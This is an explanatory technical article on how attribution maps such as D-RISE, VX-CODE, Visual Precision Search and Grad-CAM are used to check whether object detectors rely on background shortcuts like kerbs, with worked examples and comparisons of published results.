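# Attribution maps for object detectors as a test for shortcut reliance

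## What a detector outputs and what it means to rely on the surroundings

An object detector locates the objects in a photograph or video frame and names each one. It returns a list of detections, each consisting of a box around the object, a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors. Almost all current detectors are neural networks that learn from images on which people have drawn the correct boxes.

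Training pushes the network towards those boxes but does not determine which pixels it uses. The network can find a pedestrian from the head and legs, from the pavement underneath, or from a mixture. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, is a way to find out which. It is a grid of numbers the size of the image that gives each region's contribution to one chosen output, the target detection. If the numbers are high on the kerb and near zero on the person, an engineer has reason to worry about how the detector will perform on roads without kerbs. How good a reason this is depends partly on how detectors arrive at their boxes.

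### From an image to a short list of boxes

A detector computes far more boxes than it returns. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a vector containing four numbers for the corners of the box, an objectness score, and one probability for each class. The objectness score, which some detectors don't use, is the probability that the box contains an object of any class.

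Most object detectors use one of three designs. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes together at every position of a grid laid over the image. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that probably contain something, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A transformer detector starts with a fixed number of learned slots, fills them using attention (which takes a weighted mix of information from all parts of the image), and outputs either one box or "no object" for each slot.

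*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original one-stage YOLO, which used a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell, giving 98 candidates per image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-stage detector that places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at every position, roughly 20,000 on a typical image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current YOLO26, in which the dense version of the output has 8,400 candidates. The original YOLO gives each box a confidence score, which is the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by the expected overlap between the box and the true one. Multiplying that by the class probabilities gives the final score, which therefore combines how sure the network is about the class with how well the box fits.

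Many of these are near-copies around the same object. Detectors usually remove them with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring candidate, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the rest. In a face-finding example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), NMS reduces 60 windows above the score threshold to two, each within a couple of pixels of a true face. Faster R-CNN uses NMS to cut its proposals to about 2,000 before the second stage classifies them.

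Transformer detectors avoid NMS. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) trained their model, DETR, by pairing each true object with exactly one prediction and requiring "no object" from all the others, which penalizes duplicates during training. YOLO26 does something similar by default and returns at most 300 detections without NMS. It also keeps the dense output, with NMS, as an option that is usually slightly more accurate. One trained model can therefore produce two different lists of detections for the same image, and anyone explaining a detection has to know which list it came from.

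### Overlap and average precision

Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that share no area to 1 for identical boxes.

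*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how the standard accuracy score, average precision (AP), is calculated. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a hand-drawn box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every confidence threshold gives a curve. AP is the area under that curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. On COCO, the most widely used collection of labelled everyday photographs, the main score also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes reduce it, as *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018)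 explains. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 on this measure, depending on size.

This calculation does not measure which pixels led the network to produce a box. A correct box around a pedestrian counts the same whether the network used the person's outline or the kerb to detect them.

### How pixels outside a box affect it

A detector computes each box from an area of the image wider than the box itself. In a convolutional network, each internal unit depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, and pixels beyond that patch cannot affect it. Ren and colleagues report receptive fields of 171 and 228 pixels for the proposal stage of their two networks. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 8% of a square 228 pixels across, and the rest of the square is road, wall, parked cars and other people.

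Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence within the patch falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve, because central pixels reach the output by many more paths than pixels near the edge. In their analysis, the width of the influential zone grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly. The ground at a pedestrian's feet can therefore strongly influence a unit centred on the pedestrian, while a shopfront at the edge of the patch may have very little influence.

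*Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) points out that a fixed receptive field includes a lot of context around a small object but may not fit all of a large one. The extra context can be useful. In *Finding Tiny Faces* (2016), letting a face detector use the surroundings as well as the face improved accuracy by 18.9% for small faces and 1.5% for large ones. Distant pedestrians are also small, and their own pixels carry little detail.

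Other designs have no such limit on distance. The first YOLO used features from the entire image to predict every box. Redmon and colleagues presented this as an advantage because YOLO made less than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. In DETR, attention gives every slot access to the whole image. The slots also exchange information, so the box around a person can depend on the car next to them.

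These are older networks, but recent measurements show the same dependence in newer ones. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) examined sets of pixels that are sufficient on their own to produce a detection. At least some of those pixels lay outside the predicted box in 62% of cases for a YOLO model, 63% for the transformer RT-DETR and 75% for Faster R-CNN. A case counts even if only a few pixels fall just past the edge, so the figures show that detectors often use pixels outside the box, but not how much of that use matters.

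A more direct approach is to change the surroundings and count how many more objects the detector misses. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto new natural backgrounds without changing the objects' appearance, then ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90% for the least affected detector and by 227% for Faster R-CNN. Pasted images can look wrong for reasons unrelated to context, so the study also sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs by how typical each was of its scene. AP was 23 to 35% lower in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. This supports the idea that detectors rely on context but doesn't prove it, because objects in odd places may also be oddly posed or partly hidden. AP was also somewhat lower in the most typical fifth than in the middle, which would be unexpected if detectors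 simply did better in familiar scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale and position, and perform worse when a familiar scene only partly meets them.

Some detectors barely react to a change of background. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a seal detector lost only 42 of 660 detections (6.4%) when the seals appeared against offices, cities and other new backdrops. This figure is the share of detections lost, not the rise in misses, so it can't be compared directly with the COCO figures. Still, dependence on context evidently varies between trained models and needs to be checked for each one.

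AP is a poor measure for this check. On the new backgrounds, Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its usual AP even though its misses more than tripled, probably because a 42% fall in false alarms held precision up. AP fell this little even on a test designed to expose the problem. An ordinary test set usually comes from the same sources as the training set, with the same streets, cameras and framing. If pedestrians stand on pavements in both, using the pavement raises a detector's AP.

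### Object evidence, valid context and shortcuts

A detection relies on a region if changing the pixels there would change the detection. Whether this reliance is a fault depends on the region and on where the detector will be used.

A pedestrian detector trained on footage from city streets relies on the object if its boxes depend on heads, shoulders and legs and stay put when the background changes. This reliance should carry over to other places, because people look much the same there. The detector may also give a person a higher score when there is pavement nearby. In the city this context is helpful, because people will keep walking on pavements, and it may let the detector find someone who is only a dim shape sixty metres away. But suppose the same car joins a motorway, where a driver has got out of a broken-down van and is standing on the carriageway with no pavement nearby. If the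 detector needs the pavement, the score drops and it may miss the driver. The pavement is then a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change.

The network is identical in the city and on the motorway, and so is its dependence on pavements. Only the conditions differ.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the terms somewhat differently. It calls a correlation spurious when the task's designers don't regard the feature as relevant, and calls a model's reliance on such a correlation a shortcut. By that definition, using the pavement to detect pedestrians may be a shortcut even in the city. For road safety, it seems more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the cue will hold where the detector operates, but the survey's point that relevance depends on the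 task applies either way. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, like the one between pedestrians and pavements, from those that data collection introduces. If every pedestrian image in a training set came from one camera that stamps a logo in the corner, the logo would predict pedestrians only in that set.

Training does little to prevent either kind. The network receives images and boxes but no definition of a pedestrian, and the survey describes a tendency to learn whichever cue is easier or less noisy. A long, straight kerb is an easier and less noisy cue than a distant person.

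An attribution map can show that evidence for a detection lies on the kerb, but not whether relying on the kerb is acceptable. That depends on facts outside the image: which roads the car will use, how often people appear on them without a pavement, and how much harm a missed detection would cause. What counts as outside the object is also partly a convention. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors use the tap to detect a sink, then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Few people would call this reliance dangerous. They also found a detector using ski poles to predict skis, which would help less in a shop that displays skis without poles.

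A detector that fails because of context often leaves no low-scoring box to inspect. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put objects on the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. The engineer in the motorway case may therefore have to find the warning beforehand, in attribution maps of city pedestrians that the detector found easily.

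### Why classifier methods do not carry over directly

Most attribution methods began with image classifiers, which output one list of class probabilities for the whole image. An attribution map explains one number from that list. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes research on explaining detectors as still scarce compared with the work on classifiers, despite rapid growth since 2022.

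One difficulty is that a detector produces many outputs. A method that hides part of an image and measures the change has to specify which output to measure, but the detector produces a new set of candidates after the edit. The box that best matches the original pedestrian may have shifted or come from a different grid position, or there may no longer be a matching box.

An attribution method needs to explain the position of the box as well as the label. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the detector correctly found an umbrella but drew the box too large. Comparing maps for the correct and predicted boxes traced the excess to the handle. A map of the class probability alone might not show this, since the class was right.

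Neighbouring objects of the same class cause a third problem, which is constant in street scenes. Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a popular classifier method that uses a network's internal activations, to a YOLO model from 2018. Maps meant to explain the detection of one person highlighted all the objects of similar categories in the image. This makes it hard to test for shortcuts, because highlighting on a second pedestrian might mean that the first detection depends on the presence of other people, or only that the method cannot tell the two detections apart. To get around this, their own method, D-RISE, compares whole detections, box and class together.

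An engineer who suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on pavements first needs to make an attribution map for one detection and measure how much of the attribution falls outside the person. The engineer then needs to test whether the map depends on the trained network at all, since a map can look convincing when it only reflects edges in the photograph. The next step is to confirm the suspicion by changing the surroundings and running the detector again. Finally, the engineer has to decide what the result proves and how much it can count in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

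## Making a map by masking parts of the image

The most direct way to learn whether a detection depends on a region of the image is to hide that region and run the detector again. Perturbation methods build a whole map this way. They need only the detector's inputs and outputs, so they work on any detector architecture. Researchers still usually compare new perturbation methods with D-RISE, which dates from 2020.

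Hiding one small patch at a time is often not enough to produce a map. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) slid a blank square, 32 or 64 pixels wide, across photographs of a workshop where a person works beside a robot arm. The detector was YOLOv8, a one-stage model from 2023. This method produced maps for the robot's small gripper but none for the people, probably because enough of a person stayed visible wherever the square was.

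D-RISE hides about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random patterns. A region gets a high value if the detector tends to find a pedestrian when the region is visible and miss them when it is hidden.

### Making the masks

The masks come from RISE, an earlier method for classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the importance of a pixel x as the model's average score over all the masks that leave x visible:

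importance(x) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(x) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask of ones (keep) and zeros (hide), ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and f is the model's score. There are too many masks to try them all, so RISE estimates the average from a random sample.

To make one mask, D-RISE sets each cell of a small grid, usually 16 × 16, to one with probability p, normally 0.5, and to zero otherwise. It then enlarges the grid until it is one cell wider and taller than the image, blending the values between neighbouring cells (bilinear interpolation). Finally, it cuts out an image-sized window at a random offset of up to one cell. Multiplying the image by this mask turns the hidden areas black, with gradual dimming at their edges.

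In a coarse grid, neighbouring pixels disappear together, and a few thousand masks give a usable estimate. If each pixel were masked separately, the number of possible masks would be 2 to the power of the number of pixels, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output regardless of what the pixels show. The smooth enlargement avoids hard edges that the network might react to, and the random offset moves the boundaries between cells from mask to mask.

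### Scoring each masked image

Because the candidate boxes change with every mask, D-RISE has to work out which of them, if any, is still the target detection. It compares the target t with every candidate j:

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

L is the box, P is the list of class probabilities and O is the objectness score, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't have one. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

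cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) = (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

The class similarity equals 1 when the two lists of class probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. The score is the product of three factors, so a low value in any of them makes it low. A well-placed box labelled "car" hardly counts as a match for the pedestrian, and a box around a second pedestrian across the road doesn't count at all, because its IoU is zero.

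The weight of mask i is the score of the best-matching candidate, and the map H is the sum of all N masks, each multiplied by its weight:

wᵢ = maxⱼ s(t, j)

H = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

The detector's output for a masked image can be compared with any number of targets, so a single round of masking gives a separate map for every detection in the image.

### A pedestrian and a kerb

Suppose an image has only two regions, a pedestrian and a kerb. There are then four possible masks. With both regions visible, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.90 with the target, a cosine of 1.00 and an objectness of 0.80, so the weight is 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.72. The other masks give lower weights:

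| Pedestrian | Kerb | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.72 |
| visible | hidden | 0.70 |
| hidden | visible | 0.05 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.03 |

Each region's value in the map is the sum of the weights of the masks that show it. The pedestrian gets 0.72 + 0.70 = 1.42 and the kerb gets 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77.

The kerb's value of 0.77 looks high, given that hiding the kerb lowers the weight by only 0.02, whether or not the pedestrian is visible. Nearly all of that value comes from the mask that also shows the pedestrian. A region with no influence would have scored 0.75, and this constant background level must be subtracted before anyone measures the map.

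Suppose a different detector needs the kerb, so that the pedestrian alone gives a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.70. The pedestrian's value falls to 0.92. The kerb's value is still 0.77, because the mask whose weight changed doesn't show the kerb. The reliance on the kerb appears only as a smaller gap between the two values, so an engineer who looked only at the kerb's value would miss it.

### Settings and cost

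Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid for most of their maps. On an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector from 2018, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Newer cards are faster, but the detector still has to run once for each mask. To look for patterns in each class, they averaged YOLOv3 maps over 40,000 images, which would take one V100 about a month. For Faster R-CNN, they used only 5,000 images and 2,000 masks to reduce computing time.

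The grid size limits how small an object the map can separate from its surroundings. In a 1280 × 720 pixel frame, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid measures 80 × 45 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall is half a cell wide, so any mask that hides the person also hides pavement on both sides. The map then shows one warm patch over both, which a reader could easily mistake for reliance on the pavement. With a 30 × 30 grid, the cells are about as wide as the pedestrian. Petsiuk and colleagues used this finer grid for some of their maps and found them more speckled, since smaller cells need more masks for the same accuracy. Andres and colleagues tried grids of 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 and found no consistent effect on how well the maps predicted the detector's behaviour, but they had only 18 test images.

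Cropping is another way to get smaller cells. On a 320 × 320 pixel crop around the pedestrian, the cells of a 16 × 16 grid are 20 pixels wide. But the crop removes the rest of the image, so the map can't show whether the detector relies on it. The crop is also a different image, perhaps enlarged to the network's usual input size, and the detector may use different evidence in it than in the full frame. It seems safer to keep the full frame and place fine cells only around the object, with coarse cells elsewhere.

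The fill value matters because the detector still processes the hidden areas. D-RISE paints them black, which may hardly change a dark road at night, so the map could understate the road's influence. A constant fill can also create false shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues point out in their work on RISE that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of image on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring creates fewer false shapes but hides less, because networks are good at inferring the missing detail from a blurred patch and its surroundings. They made both points about scoring maps, but the same problems arise when making them.

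The number of masks determines how weak an influence the map can show. In the first pedestrian example, the average weight is 0.02 higher when the kerb is visible than when it is hidden. If masks with these weights come up at random, the standard error of that difference is about 0.01 with 5,000 masks and 0.03 with 500. Using 500 masks would lower YOLOv3's time to about seven seconds per image, and the map would still show reliance strong enough that it could make the detector miss a pedestrian, but the kerb's effect would be too small to distinguish from noise.

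### Explaining an object that the detector missed

An engineer can also give D-RISE a target that the detector didn't output. For a missed pedestrian, the engineer draws a box around the person, sets the probability of the class "person" to 1 and all others to 0, sets the objectness to 1, and runs the same procedure. The weights then measure how close the detector comes to producing that box under each mask.

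Petsiuk and colleagues made such a map for a backpack that YOLOv3 had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They interpret a map like this as a sign that the network responds to the right features but loses the object later, for instance when non-maximum suppression deletes its box. If nothing stands out, the network may never have learned the features it needs. The same technique helps explain wrong labels. When a detector labeled a television as a microwave, comparing the maps for the two labels showed that the mistake came from the television's surroundings.

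However, masking can only remove parts of the image. If the detector misses the driver on the motorway because there is no pavement, the map may be faint all over. Finding that cause requires either maps for pedestrians the detector did find or an edited image with a pavement added.

### Detectors with only one class

D-RISE works badly on some single-class detectors, and pedestrian detectors are often single-class. With one class, each list of probabilities has a single entry, and the cosine of two positive single-entry lists is always 1. If the detector also has no objectness score, the weight is just the IoU. If hiding a pedestrian's head and shoulders then cuts the detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.02 but leaves a candidate box in the same place, the weight doesn't change, so the map doesn't highlight the head and shoulders.

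Some detectors avoid this weakness. YOLOv3 has an objectness score that can fall, and a detector that reports a probability for "background" has a second entry in its list. The weakness can also appear with several classes if the detector scores each one separately. If the probabilities for two classes fall from 0.90 and 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.01, their proportion stays the same, so the cosine between the two lists is 1 even though the detector has become far less sure.

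The obvious fix is to multiply the IoU by the detector's confidence in the target class. Andres and colleagues had to do something similar for YOLOv8, because its standard software returns only the top class and one score for each box. They dropped the cosine and multiplied the IoU by that score. This solves the one-class problem, but the formula no longer checks the class. With several classes, a confident "bicycle" box in the right place would count as a pedestrian.

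### Masks that follow the edges in the image

D-RISE's cells don't follow the contents of the image. Andres and colleagues introduced D-MFPP, which instead hides superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It divides the image into superpixels at several scales, hides random sets of them, and combines the masks as D-RISE does. A kerb and a trouser leg usually fall into different superpixels, so a mask can hide one without the other, but dark trousers against dark tarmac may still end up in the same superpixel. D-MFPP also has to segment each image separately, whereas D-RISE can reuse its masks.

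This comparison and later ones rely mostly on two scores. The insertion score measures how quickly the detection returns as the regions a map ranks highest are added to a blank image (higher is better). The deletion score measures how well the detection persists as those regions are removed from the full image (lower is better).

D-MFPP gave cleaner maps than D-RISE with few masks. On the 18 workshop images, its highest point always lay inside the object's box, even with 500 masks, compared with 91% of the time for D-RISE. Its deletion score with 500 masks, counting only boxes that overlapped the target, was 0.051 against 0.070 for D-RISE (lower is better). But D-RISE scored better with 1,000 masks, at 0.052 against 0.068, and with 10,000, at 0.039 against 0.047. D-MFPP's lead at 500 masks may be chance, since it reversed at 1,000 and there were so few images. A second set, of battery parts,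 had only seven images, all of which had also been available for training. D-MFPP seems worth trying when there's time for only a few hundred masks, but there's little evidence that it beats D-RISE otherwise.

### Patches that matter only together

Random masks average over everything else in the image, which can obscure a cue that matters only in combination with another. For the detector that needs the kerb, the kerb alone raises the weight from 0.03 to 0.05 and the pedestrian alone raises it to 0.20, but together they raise it to 0.72. The interaction, a measure from game theory, is the joint gain minus the separate gains, which here is 0.69 − 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.50. It is zero for the detector that hardly uses the kerb.

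*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) introduces VX-CODE, a method designed to capture such joint effects. Calculating them exactly would require testing every combination of patches, so VX-CODE chooses patches greedily. It starts with a blank image and, at each step, adds the patch that most raises D-RISE's score (without the objectness factor), given the patches already there. It can also start with the full image and, at each step, remove the patch whose loss lowers the score most.

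Adding patches one at a time can fail at the start, when no single patch has much effect. VX-CODE can add two or three at once, which finds patches that have an effect only in combination. But with 256 patches, there are 32,640 possible pairs to test at the first step alone. Testing the patches singly and then pairing only the best 30 reduces this to 691 tests, and VX-CODE stops using pairs once it has placed a tenth of the patches. Together, these two limits cut the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds on an Nvidia A6000 card, with almost no change in the scores.

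On 1,000 COCO detections by DETR, VX-CODE with single patches had an insertion score of 0.904 against 0.839 for D-RISE, and a deletion score of 0.053 against 0.149. Using groups of three patches improved these only to 0.909 and 0.052, so most of the gain over D-RISE came from building the map step by step rather than from testing patches in groups. The comparison favours VX-CODE because its insertion score used maps made by adding patches and its deletion score used maps made by removing them, so each map was optimised for nearly the same thing that the score measures.

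The maps from the two directions can differ in how much context they include. For one surfboard, the map made by adding patches included the sea around the board, while the map made by removing them covered only the board. Both maps can be right, because the sea may help the detector when only part of the board is visible, but losing the sea may do little harm when the whole board is visible. In a test for shortcuts, the removal map alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the detector ignores its surroundings.

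Yamauchi and colleagues also trained a detector on a set of images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the corner of the object's box. For an aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted both the marker and the aeroplane. An engineer with only the D-RISE map would have spotted the shortcut but might have thought the detector ignored the aeroplane.

By default, VX-CODE can miss shortcuts that are far from the object. If the object's box covers no more than a fifth of the image, VX-CODE tests only patches whose centres lie within a seventh of the image's width or height from the box. On a 1280 × 720 frame, that is 183 pixels to each side and 103 above and below. A kerb at the pedestrian's feet is close enough to be tested, but a camera logo in the far corner isn't, so it can't appear in the map however much the detector relies on it. When looking for shortcuts,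 it is better to lift this restriction, although the run will take longer.

### Searching large vision-language detectors

Some newer detectors accept a description in words of what to find. Grounding DINO mixes features of the text and the image inside the network. Florence-2, a more general model, answers a text prompt with labels and box coordinates and gives no confidence scores. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, developed a greedy search for models of this kind. It usually divides the image into 100 superpixels and gives any set S of them the following value:

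F(S) = g(S) + 1 − g(everything except S)

Here g is the highest IoU × class confidence that any candidate box reaches when only those superpixels are visible. For Florence-2, g is the IoU alone. A set scores well if it is enough to produce the detection and the detection fails without it. With the weights from the first pedestrian example, the pedestrian gets 0.70 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.65 and the kerb gets 0.05 + 1 − 0.70 = 0.35, so the search picks the pedestrian first.

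On COCO objects that Grounding DINO had detected correctly, Visual Precision Search scored 0.546 for insertion against 0.441 for D-RISE, and 0.038 against 0.040 for deletion. On Florence-2, the main gain was in deletion, where Visual Precision Search scored 0.048 against 0.097 for D-RISE. Chen and colleagues found similar gains on older detectors, including YOLOv3 and the two-stage Mask R-CNN. In a later comparison on 100 Grounding DINO detections, Yamauchi and colleagues reported better scores for VX-CODE than for Visual Precision Search, with 0.962 against 0.946 for insertion and 0.211 against 0.300 for deletion. They used a score that VX-CODE tries to maximise and Visual Precision Search does not, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

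The results on missed objects are more useful for finding shortcuts. Chen and colleagues took COCO objects that Grounding DINO had failed to detect and searched for a part of the image that, shown alone, would let the model detect the object. They succeeded for 41% of the objects, compared with 27% using D-RISE's ranking. Something in the rest of the image had apparently been suppressing these detections, in one example a corkboard behind the object. Still, the search used the correct box and could test many partly blanked images, so some successes may come from quirks of those images rather than from removing a distraction.

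The colours of a map from either search need careful reading, because they aren't proportional to what each region adds to the score. VX-CODE gives the first patch a value of 1, and every later patch gets 1 minus the score reached before it was added. If the score is already 0.70, the next patch gets 0.30 whether it adds 0.25 or 0.02. Visual Precision Search starts the first superpixel at a fixed value and lowers each later one by the change in F it causes. If the head, legs, kerb and sky add 0.40, 0.30, 0.02 and 0, the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives the head 1, the legs 0.06, and both the kerb and the sky 0. The order is sensible, but the value for the legs is far too low for what they add. Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order, so they can't be used to detect this problem, but it would affect any calculation of how much of the map lies outside the object.

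### Reducing the cost of the search

Greedy searches are slow because they retest every remaining region after each choice. With n regions, this takes n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 5,050 for 100 regions. Visual Precision Search runs the detector twice per test, once with the set visible and once with it hidden, so 100 regions take 10,100 runs.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by working in phases. At the start of each phase, it tests all the remaining regions and accepts the best one. It then compares the other regions' gains with the best region's gain, shortlists the promising regions, saves the middling ones for a later phase and discards the very weak ones. Within the phase, it retests only candidates near the top of the shortlist, and it starts a new phase once their gains have dropped too far.

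The table gives their results for COCO objects that Grounding DINO detected correctly. "Full search" is the method of Visual Precision Search.

| Method | Regions | Detector runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | – | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Full search | 50 | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin | 50 | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| Full search | 100 | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
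| PhaseWin | 100 | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin needs about a fifth of the runs that the full search does and keeps 92% of its insertion score. PhaseWin is harder to recommend with 100 regions, because the full search with 50 regions takes less computation and does better on both scores. However, on objects that Grounding DINO had missed, PhaseWin with 100 regions restored 44% of the detections, slightly more than the full search's 41%, with less than a quarter of the computation. PhaseWin reduced computation less on Florence-2.

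A faster search can do better than a full one because a greedy search doesn't guarantee the best answer. Chen and colleagues had argued that their greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value for a given number of regions. That guarantee holds for submodular functions, where each new region adds less the more regions are already present. Gu and colleagues showed that F can't be submodular unless the regions' contributions add up. One way to see this is that F(S) and F(everything except S) always sum to 2, as 1.65 and 0.35 do for the pedestrian and kerb, so if gains shrink as regions are added to one set, they have to grow for the other. PhaseWin also has guarantees, but they depend on assumptions about how evidence accumulates in an image that are hard to check for a given detector.

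The table also counts runs per detection, but D-RISE's 5,000 runs cover every object in the image, while a search has to start again for each one. In a street scene with 20 pedestrians, D-RISE still needs 5,000 runs, PhaseWin with 50 regions needs about 10,700, and the full search with 100 regions needs 202,000. D-RISE needs fewer runs than PhaseWin once an image has about ten objects. For examining a single suspicious detection, PhaseWin gives a sharper map in fewer runs.

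### When there is no access to the network

An engineer who can't see inside a detector has to use a perturbation method, because the alternatives need the network's activations or gradients. A carmaker may buy a detector as a sealed unit, for example, or an outside assessor may only be able to send in images and receive boxes. When full access is available, Petsiuk and colleagues themselves consider methods that use activations or gradients better suited to large-scale or real-time use, because they are much faster. They claim that masking, besides not needing access, measures directly what happens when part of the image disappears and needs no rules for tracing importance back through the network.

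All these methods work best with the detector's complete list of candidates, including those with low confidence. If a supplier's software removes every box scoring below 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls to 0.45 under a mask looks the same as one the detector misses completely. The map then loses the smaller drops in score that reveal a partial dependence on the kerb. Buyers who expect to test a detector for shortcuts should therefore ask for the unfiltered candidates and their class probabilities, even if the supplier won't share the weights.

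## Making a map from the network's activations and gradients

An engineer with full access to a detector can make a map without masking any of the image. Between the image and the boxes, the network computes a series of smaller grids of numbers called feature maps, or channels. Each number is called an activation, and it is high where the network detects a certain pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or a head and shoulders in a later one. The gradient is the rate at which the target detection's score changes as an activation changes. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all the activations at once, so these methods take a fraction of a second, while D-RISE takes minutes.

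Methods that use the network's activations and gradients also build in assumptions about where the evidence can lie. For a shortcut test, this matters more than speed because some of these assumptions exclude the object's surroundings before the calculation starts.

### Grad-CAM and the averaged gradient

The best-known gradient method comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016), which was about classifiers. For a score y, it averages the gradient over all Z locations of channel Aₖ to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

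αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only regions that support the score. Enlarging L to the size of the image gives the finished map.

Averaging the gradient over locations loses no information in many classifiers, because they average each channel over the whole image before computing the class scores. A feature such as a head therefore contributes equally wherever it appears, and the gradient is the same at every location. In a detector, the gradient for one pedestrian is high around that pedestrian and low elsewhere, and averaging removes this difference.

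Suppose a layer has 100 locations. One channel responds to people and has an activation of 1 at each of two pedestrians. Another responds to kerbs and has an activation of 1 at ten locations along a kerb. The target is the left pedestrian. The gradient is 0.5 in the person channel at that pedestrian, 0.1 in the kerb channel at the piece of kerb by their feet, and zero everywhere else. Grad-CAM's weights are then 0.005 for the person channel and 0.001 for the kerb channel.

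| Location | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation at each location |
|---|---|---|
| Left pedestrian (target) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Right pedestrian | 0.005 | 0 |
| Kerb at the left pedestrian's feet | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Other nine kerb locations | 0.001 each | 0 |

In the Grad-CAM map, the pedestrian on the right is as bright as the target, although the detection doesn't depend on that pedestrian at all. 75% of the map lies outside the target, compared with 17% when each gradient is applied only at its own location. An engineer using Grad-CAM to look for shortcuts would greatly overestimate how much the detector uses context.

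Real maps have the same fault. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, showed people maps of detections in crowded photographs and asked them to draw a box around the person that the detector had found. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose the right person 14% of the time. The problem also occurs with transformer detectors. When Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, tried Grad-CAM on five of them, the highest point of the map lay inside the object's true box for only 13 to 21% of COCO detections.

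### The last layer of YOLOv3

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a further problem with YOLOv3 in the D-RISE paper and its supplement. A classifier's final features draw on every location in the image, but YOLOv3's final layer stores each candidate at a single grid location, as 85 numbers for each reference box shape. Each channel therefore holds one kind of number for the whole image, such as the "person" score for one box shape at every location.

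If an engineer applies Grad-CAM to this layer to explain one person's class score, the gradient is 1 at a single location in a single channel and 0 everywhere else. Averaging the gradient over locations gives that channel a small positive weight and all the others a weight of zero. The map is then that channel, which is high wherever YOLOv3 detects a person. Two people whose boxes come from the same channel get identical maps.

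Keeping the gradient at its own location doesn't help here, because it would leave only one cell of the map. The calculation has to start from an earlier layer, where the detection still depends on more than one location.

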